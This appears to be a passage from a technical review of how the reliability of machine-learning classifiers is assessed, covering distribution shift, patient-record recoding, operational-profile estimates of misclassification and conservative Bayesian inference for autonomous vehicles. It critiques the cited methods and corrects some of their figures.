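All four networks scored almost equally well on the ordinary test, which used data from familiar hospitals, but their accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 74% to 95%.

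Targeted retraining had less of an advantage over generic retraining on chest X-rays. With ResNet-50, it raised the AUROC on images from other hospitals from 0.748 to 0.777, and generic retraining raised it to 0.775. For skin lesions, the networks were trained on images from Vienna and tested on images from an Australian practice. Generic retraining lowered ResNet-50's AUROC from 0.787 to 0.748, while targeted retraining raised it to 0.823. Alterations that help with one kind of image can therefore worsen performance on another. Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that no catalogue of simulated changes can be complete, and recommend continued monitoring after deployment.

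### Patient records coded another way

In patient records, a numerically large change can have no clinical meaning. A blood glucose of 126 mg/dL is the same as 7.0 mmol/L, but a program designed for mg/dL would treat 7.0 as dangerously low. Numerical distance is therefore a poor measure of whether two records are clinically equivalent.

RISED, the evaluation framework by Bellibatlu and colleagues, measures how often recoding changes a decision. For a recoding φ and an alert threshold τ, the flip rate is

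PFR(φ, τ) = (1/n) × number of patients whose decision changes under φ

The framework averages this rate over a chosen set of recodings. A model passes if the whole 95% confidence interval of the average is below 5%, and fails if the whole interval is above 5%. Users can change the default limit of 5%.

They first tested a model on 2,000 artificial patient records with four changes: adding random noise at two levels, and multiplying the patient's age by 1.05 or 1.06. The flip rates ranged from 2.5% for one of the age changes to 10.1% for the stronger noise. The average was 6.4% (95% interval 5.8% to 7.0%), so the model failed. Two other types of model, with almost the same AUROC on the same data, had average flip rates of 2.7% and 1.9%.

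Whether a model passes depends on which changes are tested. Both age changes stayed below 5% and both noise levels exceeded it, so the same model would have passed on the age changes alone and failed on the noise alone. Neither kind of change is a true recoding. Multiplying age by 1.05 turns a 60-year-old into a 63-year-old, whose risk may really be different. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the noise as a baseline and recommend that hospitals test the changes they expect, such as a new version of the diagnosis codes or a switch of units.

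On real data, the models passed in five of six patient groups, with average flip rates from 0.04% to 3.6%. The sixth group had only 61 test patients, and its result of 7.8% (4.1% to 12.3%) was inconclusive. The model with the lowest rate predicted readmission of diabetes patients with an AUROC of only 0.64, and each change altered its decision for about 8 of 19,899 patients on average. A model that flags hardly anyone has few decisions that can flip, so a low flip rate, like an unchanged image label, does not show that the decisions are right.

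### Whether the worst case or the average matters

Webb and colleagues argue that most applications can accept some risk and that a large network will almost never be free of adversarial examples, so an assessor needs to know whether failures are rare enough, and proof that one exists is of little help. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, add that testers can use their whole budget on finding adversarial examples that would hardly ever occur in use. Repairing these, like removing Adams's 5,000-year faults, would barely improve reliability because they so rarely cause failures. Zhao and colleagues propose searching near inputs that are common in real use and favouring changes that look natural.

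One argument for measuring the worst case is that a probability such as one in a million holds only for the assumed distribution of changes, whereas a proof holds for every change within the radius. Real changes also recur. If low sun strikes a camera at the same junction every afternoon, the vehicle may meet the same harmful input daily, however rare it was among the random neighbours. One in a million may also not be rare enough, because a camera that takes ten pictures a second would take a million in about 28 hours.

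These are good reasons to test several distributions and set a strict target, but not to treat every adversarial example as important. In the simulated cut-ins with a self-driving truck, random position errors caused no collisions, while errors found by searching for harmful ones caused a collision in almost every run. The first result is relevant if position errors in real use resemble the random ones, and the second if a sensor fault or an attacker can produce the errors the search found.

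Developers face a similar choice in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as accurate but brittle and worst-case training as robust but conservative. It proposes training models to withstand most changes instead of all. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods using 229 models and seven image datasets. Training on worst-case examples usually improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness, but reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Methods aimed at probabilistic robustness kept more of that accuracy but protected less against the worst case. For a system that mostly receives ordinary images, the lost accuracy could outweigh the gain in robustness.

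Robustness gained for one size of change may not extend to larger ones. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier as it was trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.1. It became more robust to changes of 0.2, but its robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

The worst case matters more when the system may be attacked. If only one in a billion nearby inputs makes the model fail, random changes will almost never produce it, but an attacker who can search for it may find it quickly and use it repeatedly. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest counterexample may then matter more than the share of failures. Zhao and colleagues restrict their method to natural changes because attackers' behaviour is hard to describe with a probability distribution.

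The assessor has to establish who could alter the input, by how much and with what knowledge of the classifier. An attacker who can only put stickers on a road sign cannot set every pixel independently, so the search for misclassified inputs should cover stickers of different shapes and positions, seen from different distances. Someone with access to a hospital's image archive could change individual pixels, so the right measure for that threat is the worst case among all images whose pixel values differ from the original by no more than a small amount.

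## Combining the operational profile with robustness results

The operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, and robustness tests estimate how often a classifier fails on inputs close to a given one. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues combined the two in a model that estimates the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), and in 2022 Dong and colleagues added new estimators and further experiments. The assessor tests many slightly altered copies of each labelled input, then weights the results by how common each input is in use. If the method works, it could support a reliability claim with far fewer labels than direct operational testing.

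### The four steps

The main worked example comes from a student competition. Under the rules of Siemens Mobility's *AI Dependability Assessment Student's Challenge*, the organiser chooses a region of a unit square and a probability distribution, then draws random points and labels them red or green. Entrants train a classifier on these points and derive an upper bound on the probability that it will misclassify the next one. Dong and colleagues do this in four steps:

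1. Divide the square into cells smaller than the gap between the classes, so that each cell should have a single true label. The gap, estimated from the closest points with different labels, was 0.004013. They made each cell 0.004 wide, which gives 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate each cell's share of use, Opᵢ, from a kernel density estimate.
3. Estimate each cell's failure chance, λᵢ, by drawing random points in the cell and counting how many the classifier gets wrong.
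4. Multiply each cell's share by its failure chance and add up the products.

The third step requires a true label for every cell. A cell takes the label of the data it contains. If it contains data from both classes, its failure chance is set to 1, the most cautious value. Most cells contain no data, so the classifier itself labels random points in each one, and the majority label is treated as the true one.

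The estimate and its variance are

pmi = Σ E(λᵢ) E(Opᵢ)

V = Σ [E(λᵢ)² V(Opᵢ) + E(Opᵢ)² V(λᵢ) + V(λᵢ) V(Opᵢ)]

where E is the estimated value and V its variance. The upper bound with 97.5% confidence is the estimate plus 1.96 × √V.

### An example with four cells

In this invented example, four cells stand in for the thousands in a real assessment.

| Cell | Share of use | Failure chance | Product |
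|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.00020 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00090 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00500 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0062 |

Cell D accounts for 1% of use and 81% of the failures. If one percentage point of use moved from A to D, the total would rise to 0.0112, but if the classifier failed ten times as often in A as the assessor thought, the total would rise by only 0.0006.

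Suppose the share of D has a standard error of 0.005, and its failure chance, estimated from 100 samples, has a standard error of 0.05. If the other cells add no uncertainty, the variance is 0.0000066, and 95% of it comes from uncertainty in the share. The standard error is √0.0000066 ≈ 0.0026, so the upper bound is about 0.0112. To lower this bound, the assessor needs more data on how often D occurs, because testing more points in D would hardly change it.

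### The version for images

Images have too many cells for the assessor to test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore turn each compressed image from the density estimate back into a clean image and treat the images within a small distance of it as one region, whose weight wᵢ comes from that density. They then choose k regions at random and estimate each region's failure chance by multilevel splitting. The results combine as

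pmi = Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ

V = [Σ wᵢλᵢ² / Σ wᵢ − pmi²] / (k − 1)

If three regions have weights of 6, 3 and 1 and failure probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2, the estimated overall failure probability is 0.024, with a standard error of 0.042. The error is larger than the estimate, which is why the method needs many regions.

Testing time depends on the classifier. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, each region took 0.43 seconds, so testing 70,000 regions one after another would take about eight hours. For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, each region took 6.74 seconds, so testing 25,000 would take about 47 hours.

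### Results on test data, robots and a hospital tool

Dong and colleagues applied the model to the Siemens data, two further artificial datasets of points in a square, and the two image collections. For the images, they also tested networks trained on worst-case altered images (adversarial training).

| Data and training | Held-out error | Estimated pmi | Estimate ÷ held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
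| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.49% | 0.27 |
| Sparse artificial points | 8.00% | 0.83% | 0.10 |
| Dense artificial points | 0.79% | 0.52% | 0.66 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% | 0.02 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% | 0.6 |

They also calculated the plain average of the cells' failure chances, which ignores the profile. For the Siemens points, this average was 0.30%, lower than the weighted estimate of 0.49%, because errors cluster near the border between red and green, where the data are also densest. For the sparse points, which are spread more evenly, the two figures were nearly equal.

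For the simulated underwater robot, the weighted and plain averages were also similar. Adversarial training lowered the estimated pmi, but the detector's mean average precision on test images fell from 0.92 to 0.85. This score, at most 1, reflects both how many objects the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. The score fell most for the docking cage, from 0.91 to 0.71, and safe docking is one of the robot's requirements. So the overall pmi can improve while performance on an important object gets worse.

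Dong and colleagues also tested a real wheeled robot, a Jackal, that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut the mean average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for the one-way sign. They conclude that adversarial training can harm reliability when it lowers accuracy on ordinary images too much. They summarise the trade-off as "generalisability × robustness", where generalisability is how well the classifier handles new inputs from real use.

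The medical example is CORONET, a tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer and helps doctors decide whom to admit. It is a decision tree with 11 inputs and three possible outputs. CORONET's estimated reliability fell as Dong and colleagues allowed larger changes to the inputs. Their estimates agreed with those from 100,000 simple random samples, and their method found rare failures more easily than random sampling when the changes were very small.

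This agreement supports the sampling method, but it does not show that the estimate matches the error rate among patients, which would require comparing CORONET's predictions with the outcomes of a representative group of patients. The dependence on the size of the changes is also a problem, because a tool used on a given population has only one true pmi. An assessor who reports a figure for one size of change needs to show that inputs vary by that much in practice.

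### Why the estimates disagree with held-out error

The model assumes that the dataset mirrors real use. If it does, the error on a random held-out sample is an unbiased estimate of the pmi, so the two figures should differ only by chance. The difference is too large for that, since an error of 2.35% on MNIST's 10,000 test images means 235 mistakes, while a pmi of 0.047% would mean about five.

Dong and colleagues attribute the low figures for the artificial points to the classifiers' robustness. The classifiers' answers rarely change within a cell, so the average failure chance is low, and weighting by the profile brings the estimate closer to the held-out error. For MNIST, they point to a very uneven profile. Both observations are correct, but neither explains why two estimates of the same probability differ so much.

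For the artificial points, the empty cells are probably part of the answer. Suppose use is spread evenly over the square, the true border between red and green is the line x = 0.50, and the classifier places it at x = 0.52. The classifier gets every point between the two lines wrong, so its pmi is 2%. This strip is five cells wide and contains 1,250 cells. In an empty cell within the strip, the classifier gives the same wrong answer everywhere. That answer becomes the cell's "true" label, so the cell's estimated failure chance is zero.

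Only cells with labelled data can reveal the error. With 5,000 labelled points, about 100 would fall in the strip, and the estimate would be about 0.15% instead of 2%. With two classes, the vote can never overestimate an empty cell's failure chance, and it limits the estimate to 50%.

The results in the table fit this explanation. The estimate was furthest below the held-out error for the sparse points, which leave the most cells to be decided by the vote, and closest for the dense ones. This does not prove the explanation, because a classifier trained on sparse data may also have larger areas of error. The type of classifier may add to the effect, since the project's published code, *ReAsDL*, trains random forests on these points. A random forest combines many decision trees and gives the same answer throughout whole blocks of the square, so most of its votes will be unanimous whether they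 are right or wrong.

The Siemens Mobility task could settle the question because the company chose an artificial problem with a known result so that it could judge the entries. Anyone with the true region and distribution could calculate the classifier's actual pmi and compare it with the estimate of 0.49%. A simpler check is to give each empty cell the label of the nearest data point and see how far the estimate rises.

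The vote cannot explain the MNIST result, because every region in the image version surrounds an image whose label is known. The weighting is the more likely cause. Common kinds of digit have more images in the dataset, and therefore more regions. Choosing regions at random already reproduces the profile, so weighting them by density applies it a second time.

In the four-cell example, a dataset drawn from real use would have 70% of its images in A and 1% in D. For cells of equal size, weighting these images again by density gives

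Σ Opᵢ² λᵢ / Σ Opᵢ² ≈ 0.0004

which is about a fifteenth of the correct 0.0062. If the dataset already mirrors use, every image should have equal weight. Dong and colleagues calculated this equal-weight figure for comparison, and for MNIST with ordinary training it was higher than the held-out error of 2.35%. The weights therefore account for the whole drop to 0.047%.

Including training images may also make the estimate too low. The MNIST assessment has 70,000 regions, the same as the number of images in the whole collection, and the network had trained on 60,000 of these images. It misclassified 0.51% of the training images and 2.35% of the others.

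For CIFAR-10, the network with ordinary training has an estimated pmi of 31.5%, nearly four times its held-out error. The regions include changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Around one example image, this network misclassified 42% of the altered copies, while the adversarially trained network almost never failed. The held-out error is too optimistic if a real camera produces noise of this kind, but otherwise the pmi estimate is far too pessimistic.

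### The printed upper bound

For the Siemens points, Dong and colleagues report an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. That bound equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the variance. The formula uses the square root of the variance, 0.002, which would give a bound of 0.0088. The other two artificial datasets show the same discrepancy, and taking the square root would raise their bounds from 0.0083 to 0.0156 and from 0.0053 to 0.0080.

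Either the calculation left out the square root or, as seems more likely, the column labelled "variance" contains standard errors. With the kernel they used, no cell of the Siemens square can have a share above about 0.000064. Even if every share were uncertain by its full value, the formula would give a variance below 0.000001, so 0.000004 is too large to be a variance. If the column does contain standard errors, the printed bound follows correctly from the formula.

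But the bound would then be only 0.2% above the estimate, which is implausibly precise for a profile estimated from a limited set of points. The formula adds the variances as if errors in different cells were independent, but the kernel's bandwidth is 50 cell widths, so neighbouring cells have almost the same error in their estimated shares. If the errors of 100 equally important cells rise and fall together, the standard error of their sum is ten times what the formula gives. The held-out error of 0.0180 is well above both possible bounds.

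### Checking the seven assumptions

The competition rules require an argument that each assumption is valid, and this argument may rest on plausibility, physical properties or statistical tests. Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions. The table combines the checks they suggest with some others.

| Assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|
| The classes have a gap between them, and the data are sufficient to estimate it | Recalculate the gap as labelled data arrive, and redraw the cells if it shrinks |
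| The dataset mirrors real use | Compare its conditions and categories with recordings from operation |
| Every input in a cell smaller than the gap has the same true label | Ask specialists to label several inputs from the same cell |
| The classifier does better than guessing in every cell | Ask people to label a sample of empty cells, chosen in proportion to use |
| All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Compare the random changes with repeated recordings of the same scene |
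| Errors in the estimated shares and failure chances are independent | Resample whole missions or patients, repeat all four steps and measure the spread |
| In the image version, most uncertainty comes from choosing only some regions | Repeat the estimate with other bandwidths, compression networks and sampling settings |

The gap is doubtful in the Siemens example itself. The red and green regions of a square share a border, so there is no gap unless the distribution leaves an empty strip along it. Without such a strip, the distance between the closest red and green points depends on how many points the organiser drew, and would shrink towards zero as more were drawn. The two other artificial datasets are consistent with this, with an estimated gap of 0.0044 for the sparse points and 0.0020 for the dense ones.

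There may be a true gap between real photographs of different objects. But a new set of images can contain borderline cases that an earlier sample missed, and some images show more than one object. Dong and colleagues removed images with several labels before estimating the gap for the underwater robot. Results based only on the remaining images would not cover a scene with both a pipe and a gas canister.

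The assumption that the classifier beats guessing in every cell is the hardest to check. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some areas, and suggest finding these areas or paying people to label more cells. To claim a pmi below 0.001, the assessor must show that cells with a wrong vote account for less than 0.1% of use. Showing this with 95% confidence would require people to label about 3,000 cells, chosen in proportion to use, and find no wrong votes. But 3,000 labelled demands without a failure would support the same claim without cells or votes. The model therefore saves labels only if the assessor has another good reason to trust the votes.

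Dong and colleagues expect inputs within a cell to differ only by small amounts of noise, which makes a uniform distribution reasonable. They accept that changes such as those in lighting may follow other distributions and that a safety case has to justify the choice of distribution.

They also concede that the independence assumption is hard to justify and say they adopted it largely to keep the mathematics tractable. Bayesian methods that estimate the cells jointly might relax it. Resampling is simpler, and the spread of its results would include errors that neighbouring cells share.

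They consider the last assumption reasonable when k is much smaller than the number of available regions and the other estimates are reliable. The MNIST assessment does not meet the condition on k because it used as many regions as there are images. The variance formula also divides by k − 1 even if a few heavily weighted regions dominate the average. If 1,000 regions have weights so uneven that they provide only as much information as 100 equally weighted ones, the formula gives a standard error about a third of the correct size.

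Simple random sampling of labelled operational inputs can estimate the overall failure rate as rigorously as the model does and with weaker assumptions, although Dong and colleagues doubted that any other method could. It needs a representative sample, independent demands and correct labels, but no class gap, density estimate or assumption about nearby inputs. However, the model can break the failure rate down by region, which a small random sample cannot do. Engineers can use this breakdown to decide where to collect data or improve the classifier, even if they do not trust the model's estimate of the overall rate.

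### Proofs and retraining

Proofs of robustness could partly remedy some of these weaknesses. For the same competition, Deutschmann and Timpl, in *dependable classification*, trained a neural network and used mathematical bounds on its outputs to guarantee local robustness. Such a proof could replace random sampling within a cell. If it covers 90% of a cell whose label is known, and we assume inputs are spread evenly, the assessor can conservatively set the failure chance to 10%. Dong and colleagues suggest using proofs in this way, although their text sets the failure chance to the share that the proof covers, which must be a slip. However, a proof cannot correct a wrong label. In the strip between the true border and the classifier's, it would show that the classifier always gives the same answer, even though that answer is wrong.

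In 2021 Zhao and colleagues also planned to use the model in a cycle of testing and retraining. Developers would search for realistic failures near common inputs, retrain the classifier on them, reassess it, and repeat until the estimate met the target.

This cycle directs effort towards failures that matter in use, but it also increases the influence of errors the model misses. If the classifier's vote hides an area of error, the estimate may meet the target even though the classifier still fails there. Repeated reassessment with the same data also gives a classifier several chances to pass by luck. Developers can guard against both problems by setting aside a random sample of labelled inputs from real use and testing the classifier on it only once, after the last round of retraining.

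## Adding prior evidence by conservative Bayesian inference

Before operational testing begins, a developer may already have evidence of reliability, such as results from thousands of simulations or verification of a simple backup system that stops the vehicle when the learned part fails. Bayesian inference can combine such evidence with the test results. The assessor gives each possible failure rate a prior probability based on the earlier evidence, then multiplies it by the chance that a system with that rate would produce the observed test results. After rescaling, the products give the probability that a claim about the failure rate is true, which a classical confidence level does not.

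### Why a full prior is risky when failures are few

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that an industrial vehicle's failure probability per mile is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 1,000. Many priors fit this belief. Here are two:

- Prior A puts the 90% on a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% on 1 in 100.
- Prior B puts the 90% on 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000.

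After 500 miles without a failure, the chance that the claim is false is 0.07% under prior A and 6.6% under prior B, about 90 times as high. The results differ because a bad vehicle would almost certainly have failed by now under prior A, but had a 61% chance of driving 500 miles without a failure under prior B.

Data from many failures would usually outweigh the differences between priors, but a safe system produces few or no failures in testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that assessors often choose a prior because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy, and so add beliefs they can't justify. Even a uniform prior, which treats all probabilities of a fatal accident per mile from 0 to 1 as equally likely, implies a 50% chance that a car kills someone at least every other mile on average.

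### Partial beliefs and the worst-case prior

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks the assessor for only a few numbers. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to road vehicles, these are:

- an engineering goal ε, the failure rate that the developers tried to achieve;
- the prior confidence θ that they achieved it;
- a floor below which the failure rate cannot lie, for example because tyres and engines sometimes fail even if the software is perfect.

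Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. CBI finds the one that gives the least support to the claim that the failure rate is at most p. Zhao and colleagues prove that, after k failures in n miles, this worst-case prior has only two points. It puts probability θ on a "good" rate g, between the floor and ε, and 1 − θ on a "bad" rate b, at or just above p or higher. The confidence in the claim is then at least

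θ gᵏ(1 − g)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [θ gᵏ(1 − g)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − θ) bᵏ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

Probability between ε and p supports the claim, so the worst-case prior has none there. The proof moves all the probability below ε to g, the failure rate no higher than ε that makes the test results least likely, and the rest to b, the rate above p that makes them most likely. If the tests produce no failures, g equals ε and b lies just above p.

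For the industrial vehicle, the worst case is therefore prior B. It gives 93.4% confidence after 500 failure-free miles and reaches 95% after about 830, compared with about 3,000 for the classical method. But the theorem gives zero confidence in any claim stricter than the goal, no matter how long the test runs, because the only belief the assessor stated about rates below ε was the floor.

### Death-free miles for a road vehicle

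Zhao and colleagues apply the theorem to the death rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The developers aim for a car 100 times safer, so ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The claim is that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, so p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

The calculation is easiest with odds. If θ = 0.9, the odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9 = 2.11. Driving n miles without a death multiplies them by approximately e^((p − ε)n), which gives

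n = ln(2.11) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

If θ = 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the test has to multiply them by 171. This takes 5.14 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸), or about 476 million miles. The classical method requires 275 million miles, which is between the two CBI figures and close to the one for θ = 0.5.

### What one death does to the requirement

After a death, the worst case among death rates that meet the goal shifts from the goal itself to the floor, because a car at the floor is the least likely to have killed anyone. Zhao and colleagues set the floor at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. The table gives the total miles needed to support the same claim at 95% confidence.

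| Prior confidence θ | No deaths | One death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| 0.5 | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 0.8 | 144 million | 1.63 billion |
| 0.9 | 69 million | 1.56 billion |

For θ = 0.9, a single death multiplies the requirement by more than 22. The prior confidence, which changed the requirement sevenfold before, now changes it by only about a quarter.

The floor matters much more. It has no effect on the result without a death, but after one death each tenfold reduction in the floor adds about 211 million miles. A floor of zero would then make the claim impossible to support, because a car with a fatality rate of zero could not have caused the death.

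A floor of 10⁻¹⁵ means one death in more than 300 years of all US driving, at about 3 trillion miles a year. Tyre failures alone probably kill people more often than that. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² would lower the requirement for θ = 0.9 from 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million, so before the first death occurs, an assessor should look for evidence that supports a higher floor.

The gap between CBI and other methods widens with more deaths. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet that has had 43 deaths and needs to show a rate at least 20% below that of human drivers. A uniform prior requires 6.4 billion miles and CBI 78.9 billion. They defend the difference as serving public safety, but much of it comes from the very low floor.

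### Logs that omit the type of failure

The calculation for deaths involves only one type of failure. The vehicle monitor that Salako and Muhammad study has two, false alarms and misses. In August 2026 they extended CBI to logs that record each failure but not its type.

Let P be the probability that a decision is a false alarm and Q the probability that it is a miss. The assessor is 90% confident that P + Q is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a figure taken from the road example for illustration. The floor can apply to the total P + Q, or to P and Q separately.

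In the first scenario the monitor makes no errors, and the number of decisions needed for 95% confidence is the same with either floor and either kind of log. In the second scenario the monitor reaches 95% confidence in some bound and then fails once. Salako and Muhammad ask how many further correct decisions would restore that confidence. Each combination of floor and log has its own theorem.

| | Log omits the type of failure | Log gives the type |
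|---|---|---|
| Floor on the total only | Confidence can recover | Confidence drops to zero permanently |
| Floor on each type | Confidence can recover | Confidence can recover, sometimes much more slowly |

To see why confidence can drop to zero, suppose that the failure was a false alarm. The probability of one false alarm and n − 1 correct decisions, in the observed order, is

P(1 − P − Q)ⁿ⁻¹

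A floor on the total allows a good monitor to have P = 0, so that all its rare failures are misses. The worst-case prior puts the whole 90% on such a monitor. A monitor with P = 0 can't raise a false alarm, so the first false alarm reduces its probability to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it again. If the log omits the failure type, the formula starts with P + Q instead of P. Because P + Q is never zero, later successes seem able to restore confidence after the same history. An assessor who applies CBI to the incomplete log may therefore believe that the result is conservative when it is dangerously optimistic.

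With a floor on each failure type, the effect of knowing the type depends on how close the claim is to the goal. Suppose each floor is 10⁻¹⁵ and the claim is 100 times looser than the goal. After one failure, the assessor needs about 1.49 billion decisions in total if the type is unknown and 1.57 billion, about 5% more, if it is known. But if the failure comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, the claim is less than 1% above the goal. Salako and Muhammad find that restoring confidence then takes about 10 trillion more decisions if the type is known, roughly a thousand times as many as if it is unknown.

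Better logging would let analysts determine the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad suggest recording the monitor's inputs and output for every decision, so that analysts can label each decision by a rule that is fixed in advance and doesn't use the monitor's own score.

Knowing the type does not restore confidence by itself, as the top right cell of the table shows. The assessor also needs evidence for a floor on each type of error. Odd as it seems, confidence in a monitor requires this evidence of imperfection because it excludes the belief that a good monitor never raises a false alarm. Hardly anyone would hold that belief about a learned component, so the zero in the table reflects the incomplete prior more than the monitor. The evidence that Salako and Muhammad suggest includes a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors. Such studies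 support a floor above zero, though not a precise value.

If an old log doesn't record the types of failure, the assessor can calculate the confidence for every possible combination of types and report the lowest. Salako and Muhammad prove that this procedure is safe. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two misses or one of each. If the only floor is on the total, the lowest confidence is zero.

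### When a clean record lowers confidence

The theorems so far assume that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt this assumption. In its model, x is the probability that any given test fails, and λ is the probability that a failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger. The assessor states a probability that failures cluster but does not have to say how strongly.

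In the first example, the assessor is 75% confident that a system's failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 10,000. As the system passes more tests, confidence in the claim rises, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero.

The fall comes from the possibility of perfect clustering, in which a system either passes every test or fails every test. If such a system has a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000, it has a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests in a row. A system with independent failures and a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, which meets the goal, has only a 0.005% chance. An extremely long clean record is therefore evidence for the worse system. In practice, perfect clustering could mean that all the test inputs were easy, or that the procedure for checking results misses failures.

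A few failures can help, because a mixture of passes and failures rules out perfect clustering. Confidence can then approach certainty after enough successes, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests required, and consecutive failures increase it further. But if the assessor's prior belief in clustering is at least as strong as the belief that the system meets its goal, a few isolated failures permanently reduce confidence to zero.

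If the system may have no faults at all, a clean record never lowers confidence, but doubt about independence still limits it. With a prior probability θ of no faults and φ of clustering, confidence in a small bound p can rise only to

θ / [θ + (1 − p)φ]

For θ = 0.7 and φ = 0.1, the limit is 87.5%. Raising it to 95% would require φ below about 0.037. Salako and Zhao consider a fault-free system plausible for simple nuclear protection software but not for a self-driving car.

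The assumption of independence can therefore matter a great deal. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests, and the target failure probability is 1 in 100,000. If the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the system's failure probability is 0.000047. If the assessor doubts their independence, the bound can be as high as 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. More clean tests will not remove this doubt. The assessor needs evidence about the tests themselves, which could come from spreading them over many days and places, and from inserting known failures to see whether the checking procedure catches them.

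### Where the prior confidence comes from

The 69-million-mile requirement depends on being 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. An obvious objection is that nobody could know this.

Zhao and colleagues reply that the assessor could base the confidence on past systems, by finding what share of those that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults. They expect the strongest evidence to come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, because engineers can verify it by established methods. Simulated operation without failures could add to this confidence. They do not accept a fall in how often human safety drivers take over as direct evidence of safety, partly because drivers may intervene less as they come to trust the car. Salako and Muhammad add formal methods for obtaining probabilities from experts, which US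 nuclear risk assessments have used, and recommend repeating the calculation with every value of θ that remains defensible.

These replies are more convincing for a nuclear protection system than for a new kind of learned driver, which has few predecessors with long records. The result is also very sensitive to θ. Lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.8 increases the required death-free driving from 69 million to 144 million miles, while raising it to 0.95 removes the need for road testing. CBI is guaranteed to add no optimism to the stated beliefs, but it can't correct a value of θ that was set too high.

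### Conservative for one measure, optimistic for another

An assessor may want to know the expected death rate as well as the probability that the car meets a bound. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing the worst-case prior from the first calculation for the death rate gives results that are too optimistic.

For the car with θ = 0.9 after one million death-free miles, the prior that gives the least confidence in human-level safety puts the 10% doubt just above the human death rate. The expected rate is then about 1.2 deaths per billion miles. The prior that gives the highest expected rate puts the doubt on a rate of about one death per million miles. A car that dangerous would still have a 35% chance of completing the test without a death, and the expected rate rises to about 39 deaths per billion miles, more than 30 times the figure under the first prior.

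The reverse mistake is also optimistic. After 69 million miles, the prior that is worst for the expected rate would give 96% confidence in human-level safety instead of 95%. Choosing the measure first and then using the theorem proved for it avoids both mistakes. A prior is conservative only for a particular measure, so an assurance case that calls a prior "conservative" needs to name the measure.

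### Popov's case against the black box

Zhao and colleagues use CBI to treat the vehicle as a black box, with the same accident rate for every mile. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that this can hide a decline in safety, because accident rates differ between driving conditions and the mix of conditions can change.

In Popov's invented example, a fleet drives in five conditions. The expected accident rate is 6.6 per 1,000 miles in the worst condition and 1.3 to 2.5 in the others. Popov's "white-box" model starts with a full prior for the accident rate in each condition and another for the operational profile, with an expected 10% of miles in the worst condition. The fleet then drives 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the worst condition.

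The estimated rate falls in every condition. But the model also updates the profile, which raises the expected share of the worst condition from 10% to 23%. The overall expected rate therefore rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles, even though no accident has occurred. The probability that the rate is at most 2 per 1,000 miles falls from 41% to 36%, whereas a black-box calculation with the same overall prior raises it to 56%.

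Popov reports 54% for CBI, which is too high because the calculation applies the 41% belief to rates of at most 1 per 1,000, when the belief is about rates of at most 2 per 1,000. With this error corrected, CBI leaves the probability at 41%. This is still above the white-box figure, so Popov's point holds.

Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI is conservative only relative to other priors used with the same evidence and the same statistical model. If the CBI calculation had included the five conditions, it would have been conservative here too. Logs that omit the type of failure cause the same problem, and it supports Popov's advice to record miles and accidents separately for each condition.

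The white-box model also has weaknesses. The updated profile is right only if the 500 miles reflect future use. If the developers deliberately chose difficult roads for testing, the old profile should stay, and the expected rate would fall to about 2.0 per 1,000 miles. Popov acknowledges that the model treats the accident rates in different conditions as independent, although one software fault could cause accidents in several of them. The black-box model makes the opposite assumption, that a mile in one condition is equally informative about all the others. Popov had no field data detailed enough to test either assumption.

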